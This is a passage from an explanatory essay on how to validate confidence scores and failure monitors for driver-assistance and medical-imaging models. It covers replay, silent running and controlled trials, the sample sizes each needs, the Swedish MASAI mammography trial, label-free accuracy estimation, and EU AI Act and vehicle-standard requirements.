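Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment when NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March, according to the Reuters story carried by KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Tesla's answers to the letter were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public reply, recall or decision to close the case.

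## What validation would show that a measure works in use

NHTSA had to ask Tesla for counts of misses and false alarms after millions of cars were already on the road. A manufacturer can collect these figures before release. The available tests differ in cost and in which of the three senses of transfer (value, ranking and usefulness) they can establish.

### Six kinds of test

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
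|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged data | Value and ranking on recorded inputs, and when an alarm would have come | What would have happened after the alarm |
| New sites and conditions | Whether value and ranking survive a change of place | Usefulness, and results at sites unlike those tested |
| Closed-loop simulation with injected faults | Usefulness inside the simulator | How often each fault occurs in reality |
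| Silent running beside the live system | Value, ranking, false alarms and warning times on live inputs | How people and the system respond to alarms |
| Controlled comparison with and without the score | Usefulness in one workflow | Which part of the workflow helped |
| Monitoring after release | Whether value and error rates drift | Usefulness, because a prevented failure leaves no record |

The cheapest way to validate a measure is replay, in which engineers run recorded sensor data through the software again and compare its output with a more reliable account of what was there. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, point out that this allows many versions of the software to be tested on the same recordings. They also found no common method for testing perception on real roads, and no agreement on how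 well it must perform. Replay can show when a monitor raises an alarm, but not how the alarm would change the car's path, because that path is already recorded.

In tests at new sites, the number of sites matters more than the number of images. If a score passes at five hospitals chosen at random, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail at fewer than 45% of hospitals, however many scans those five supplied. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review, describes a sepsis model already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. Its AUROC was 0.63, and routine use had not revealed that its calibration had decayed.

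Simulation lets engineers test how the system responds to faults. They can freeze a camera image or delete a pedestrian from the detector's output, then run the same scene with and without the monitor connected. The difference in the number of collisions directly measures the monitor's usefulness, but only for the faults the engineers thought of and the sensors they managed to simulate. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests indispensable because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

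In silent running, the monitor runs on the live system and records its alarms, but nobody sees them and the system does not act on them. This gives realistic false-alarm rates, but it can't reveal closed-loop shift, which begins only when the system starts acting on the score.

A controlled comparison randomly assigns drives or patients to a system that uses the score or to one that doesn't. It is the only one of the six tests that measures real-world usefulness without requiring a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

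Monitoring after release provides weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. It should include regular checks on a random sample of *confident* outputs. If people review only the outputs that the system flags, they may never find its confident mistakes.

### A study of one driving monitor

Consider a monitor that uses a camera network's confidence to warn the driver of a car with driver assistance. Its makers could run it silently in many cars, following a plan they had written down before the first drive:

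- A failure is an event in which the car would have hit something or left the road if the driver had not stepped in. Reviewers who can't see the score decide this by simulating the next few seconds from the recording.
- The engineers choose the alarm threshold using earlier drives. They change neither the threshold nor the software during the study.
- An alarm catches a failure only if it comes 6 to 60 seconds beforehand. An attentive driver at 65 mph needs at least 3.6 seconds, so 6 seconds leaves some room for one who is looking away. The upper limit prevents an alarm from getting credit for an unrelated failure much later.
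- Any other alarm is false, and the monitor may raise at most one false alarm per 100 hours.
- The results appear separately for day, night, rain, fog and low sun.

Even one false alarm per 100 hours may be too many. If a car fails once per 10,000 hours and the monitor catches 90% of failures, drivers would get an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones in that time. More than 99% of the alarms would be false, and drivers might well learn to ignore them.

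The study should also compare the monitor with three simpler substitutes. The first is a constant score, equal to the share of moments when the car is driving safely. If the constant does well on a measure, as it would on ECE, a good result on that measure doesn't show that the monitor works.

The second comparison moves the monitor's alarms to random moments in other drives. At one alarm per 100 hours, the shuffled alarms would catch about one failure in 6,700 by chance. A stricter version shuffles the scores only among moments with the same weather and light, then recomputes the AUROC for failures. If the AUROC stays well above 0.5, at least that much of the score's success comes from recognising bad conditions.

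The third substitute is a simple sensor check, such as an alarm that sounds when the contrast of the camera image falls below a limit. The researchers should set the limit so that the check raises as many false alarms as the monitor. If the check then catches as many failures as the monitor, with as much warning, the network's confidence has added nothing beyond what the simple check provides.

### How many failures the study needs

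If a monitor misses a share $p$ of failures, and the failures are independent, the chance that it catches all of $n$ failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect record:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a measure misses none of 300 failures, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the car fails once per 10,000 hours, collecting 300 failures takes 3 million hours of driving. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driven eight hours a day, would need more than ten years. Running the measure silently in 10,000 customers' cars, also driven eight hours a day, would take about five weeks.

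| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed, with none missed | Hours at one failure per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 | 3 million |
| 5% or more | 59 | 590,000 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 290,000 |
| 20% or more | 14 | 140,000 |

A study of this size would often reject a good monitor, because one that misses 0.5% of failures, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300. A study that allows one miss needs 473 failures to support the same claim, and a study that allows two needs 628.

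Claiming a catch rate below 99% is probably more realistic, since even the better monitors in simulated driving missed more than 1% of failures when predicting them three seconds ahead. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 82% to 95%. If the system fails once every 10,000 hours, observing 100 failures would take about a million hours.

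A study can compare the monitor with the sensor check on the same failures. Suppose 14% of failures are caught only by the monitor and 4% only by the check. The study would need about 140 failures for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each method ran in a separate group of cars, and the monitor caught 90% of failures and the check 80%, the study would need about 200 failures per group.

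Reporting results separately for each condition requires far more hours of driving. Suppose fog makes up 2% of driving and the car fails once per 1,000 hours in it. Collecting 300 failures in fog would then take 300,000 foggy hours, or 15 million hours of ordinary driving. Sending the cars to foggy places would be much quicker, as long as the results for fog are kept separate from the overall rate. All these figures assume that failures are independent. Twenty cars failing in the same fog bank on the same morning would provide much less evidence than 20 failures on different days.

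A controlled comparison can need fewer hours than ruling out a 1% miss rate because it requires less precision. If alarms halve the failure rate, from one per 10,000 hours to one per 20,000, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after about 70 failures across both groups, or roughly 470,000 hours in each group. The failures counted would have to be events such as emergency braking, because waiting for 70 crashes would be unacceptable.

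### What simulation and staged faults can replace

Most of the three million hours would pass without a failure. On a test track, engineers can produce 300 failures in weeks by smearing mud on a lens, switching on a fog machine or pushing a dummy into the road. A simulator can produce them overnight. These tests can measure how often the monitor catches each kind of failure, and how early.

Staged tests do not show how common each kind of failure is, or which kinds nobody has thought of. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of staged failures, and 80% of real failures are of the staged kinds. The other 20% involve situations the tests did not include, such as an overturned truck, and the monitor misses half of those. Its true miss rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, more than ten times the rate in the staged tests.

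Road data can limit this risk without supplying all 300 failures. If the first 59 real failures are all of kinds that the engineers have staged, we can be 95% confident that other kinds make up less than 5% of failures. Even if the monitor missed all of those, its overall miss rate would be below about 6%. Collecting 59 failures takes 590,000 hours instead of 3 million, but it supports a weaker claim. The claim also assumes that staged fog affects the cameras as real fog does. Because it combines two statements that each have 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%.

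Measuring the false alarm rate requires hours of ordinary driving, which staged faults can't replace, because anything that happens on the road can cause a false alarm. False alarms are common enough to count quickly. If one occurred every 100 hours, 10,000 hours of driving would yield about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden tested an image model's score by its effect on outcomes. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without the model. Without it, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe.

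*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a screening process in which a model's risk score, from 1 to 10, determined how many radiologists read each examination. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. Radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first looking without them.

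At a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled, the trial's AI group had a detection rate of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women. The trial would have stopped if the rate had been 3 or lower.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the detection and workload figures for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These cancers, which screening missed, took longer to count.

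| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms (women recalled without cancer) | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

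Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this is weak evidence of a reduction. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be higher with AI. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a Lancet press release published by ecancer, still presents the difference as a reduction. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening causes at most 20% more interval cancers, and the confidence interval's upper limit, 18% more, is just within that margin.

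The larger share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. The AI group had 420 cancers in all, found at screening or afterwards, and the other group had 355, although random assignment should give similar numbers. Chance may explain part of the gap, but without AI some of the extra cancers would probably have been found only after the two years, or never, and finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is no benefit. The AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade form of early cancer, which is reassuring, but as Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths.

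### Why the trial validates a workflow

The trial did not test whether the score is calibrated in the sense used for classifiers. The manufacturer had set the levels so that each would contain about a tenth of examinations, so a score of 10 means "in the top tenth" and is not a probability of cancer. In the AI group, 3,800 women had a score of 10. Even if all 338 cancers found at screening were among these women, fewer than 9% of them had one.

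The levels did not transfer exactly, even as ranks. Only 7.2% of examinations had a score of 10, rather than 10%. The researchers had set the cutoff for extra-high risk using scores from the local screening population, and it flagged 1.2% of examinations, close to the intended 1%. The results were still good, which fits the idea that a measure can remain useful when its values do not transfer exactly.

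Radiologists also saw marks on the images along with each woman's score while reading. Hernström and colleagues explain that this was meant to make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. Radiologists often disagreed with the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women it had flagged as extra-high risk. Following it more closely might have caused many more false alarms.

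We can estimate how a shuffled score would have done. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that two readers find 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. In the AI group, about 93% of examinations had a single reader. If the software had chosen these at random and given no other help, we would expect about 0.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 than with standard reading, but the trial found 1.4 more. The software almost certainly helped, but the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the score and how much from the marks. That would require another group of women, whose radiologists saw the marks but not the scores.

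Gains in detection have differed between workflows. A 2026 review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by only 4%. In a Korean study, where one radiologist normally reads each image, detection was 13.8% higher with AI. The review combines these results with the Swedish trial's to give an overall increase of 13%, but advises against using that figure because the three trials were designed to answer different questions.

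Evidence from ordinary use is similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, with similar recall rates. That study did not assign women at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Swedish trial was randomised, but it used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Kristina Lång, its lead researcher, wants continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes introduce AI.

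### Estimating accuracy without labels

Monitoring after release is slow when the right answers arrive late. The Swedish researchers had to wait two years to count interval cancers. Some engineers therefore try to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence alone.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of one hospital's labelled scans. An engineer finds the confidence threshold that 80% of those scans exceed, say 0.62. If 70% of the unlabelled scans at another hospital exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy there is 70%.

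Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) describe MOVAL, a free software tool that builds on this and similar methods, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. MOVAL adjusts the confidence separately for each class, because a model trained on few examples of a disease tends to be underconfident about it and overconfident about common conditions. For each task, it averages three performance estimates made this way. They tested MOVAL in 6,572 scenarios across six tasks, including scenarios with skin photographs from other institutions and MRI scans from other machines.

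On the three classification tasks, MOVAL's accuracy estimates were wrong by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. For the skin photographs, which came from seven institutions, its average error was 3.9 points. Using the classifier's average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 20.8 points, and ordinary temperature scaling reduced that to 11.0.

MOVAL's estimates are less accurate for the figures that doctors often need most. Its estimates of sensitivity, the share of real cases that the classifier finds, were wrong by 15.8 points on average across the classification tasks, and its estimates of precision by 24.1 points. Most of the scenarios also used artificially altered images. Of the 197 kinds of shift in the classification tests, only the seven sets of skin photographs were natural.

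No method of this kind can work for every shift, as Garg and colleagues prove. Suppose a program diagnoses an illness whenever a scan shows a shadow. At the first hospital, 10% of patients are ill, and shadows appear in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so the program is right 90% of the time. At a second hospital, half of all scans show a shadow. There are at least two possible explanations:

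- The illness is more common there and affects half the patients. Shadows are as closely linked to it as before, and the program is still right 90% of the time.
- Something else, such as an old infection, also causes shadows there. Half the patients with a shadow are ill, as at the first hospital, and the program is right only about 74% of the time.

The unlabelled scans could be identical in both cases, so nothing in them can settle which explanation is true.

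In a more ordinary failure, confidence stops tracking accuracy. The pedestrian classifier was less accurate at night but just as confident as by day, so an accuracy estimate based on its confidence score would be far too high for the taxi fleet that works evenings.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues say that MOVAL is meant for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. It assumes that the labels mean the same thing and the patients are similar where the classifier was developed and where it is used, and it works best if each disease is about equally common. They recommend manual review or more labels if the estimated accuracy falls below the acceptable level, if the different confidence scores disagree, or if the estimated mix of diseases has changed a lot.

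I would label a small sample first wherever possible. If a classifier's true accuracy is about 80%, checking some 70 randomly drawn scans gives an estimate with a typical error of 3.9 points, the same as MOVAL's on the skin photographs. This check requires no assumption about how the new hospital differs. MOVAL makes more sense as a low-effort daily warning between such checks. It can't serve as evidence that a confidence score works in a new place, because its estimate depends on assuming much of that already.

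### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article does not define "appropriate" with a number, but its second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

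An accuracy figure alone could mislead a buyer. The rescue robot's network, for example, was highly accurate but left nearly all of the real scene unlabelled. Argüello Ron and colleagues link their advice on fuller reporting to Article 15 and to Article 13, which covers making a system's outputs understandable to its users.

These requirements do not yet apply. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the deadlines. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to have technical standards ready before companies must comply.

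Standards for vehicles are older, but early versions left the choice of tests largely to manufacturers. Hoss and colleagues reviewed several in 2021. ISO/PAS 21448, which covers accidents in which no part has broken, required manufacturers to identify events that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as poor weather, and to assess their effect. It did not specify how to test perception. A draft of UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, required a safety argument backed by evidence. To support a claim that perception was good enough, a manufacturer had to report the rates of missed and falsely detected objects, but other measures were optional.

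ISO replaced the first of these with a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. In 2024 it added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles.

A United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping on motorways came closer to requiring a test of a monitor. According to Hoss and colleagues, the car must be able to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range. The manufacturer must demonstrate compliance to a separate technical service, which chooses the details of the test scenarios for sensor range, such as where to place a pedestrian near the edge of the sensors' view. This makes it harder for the manufacturer to tune a car to the test.
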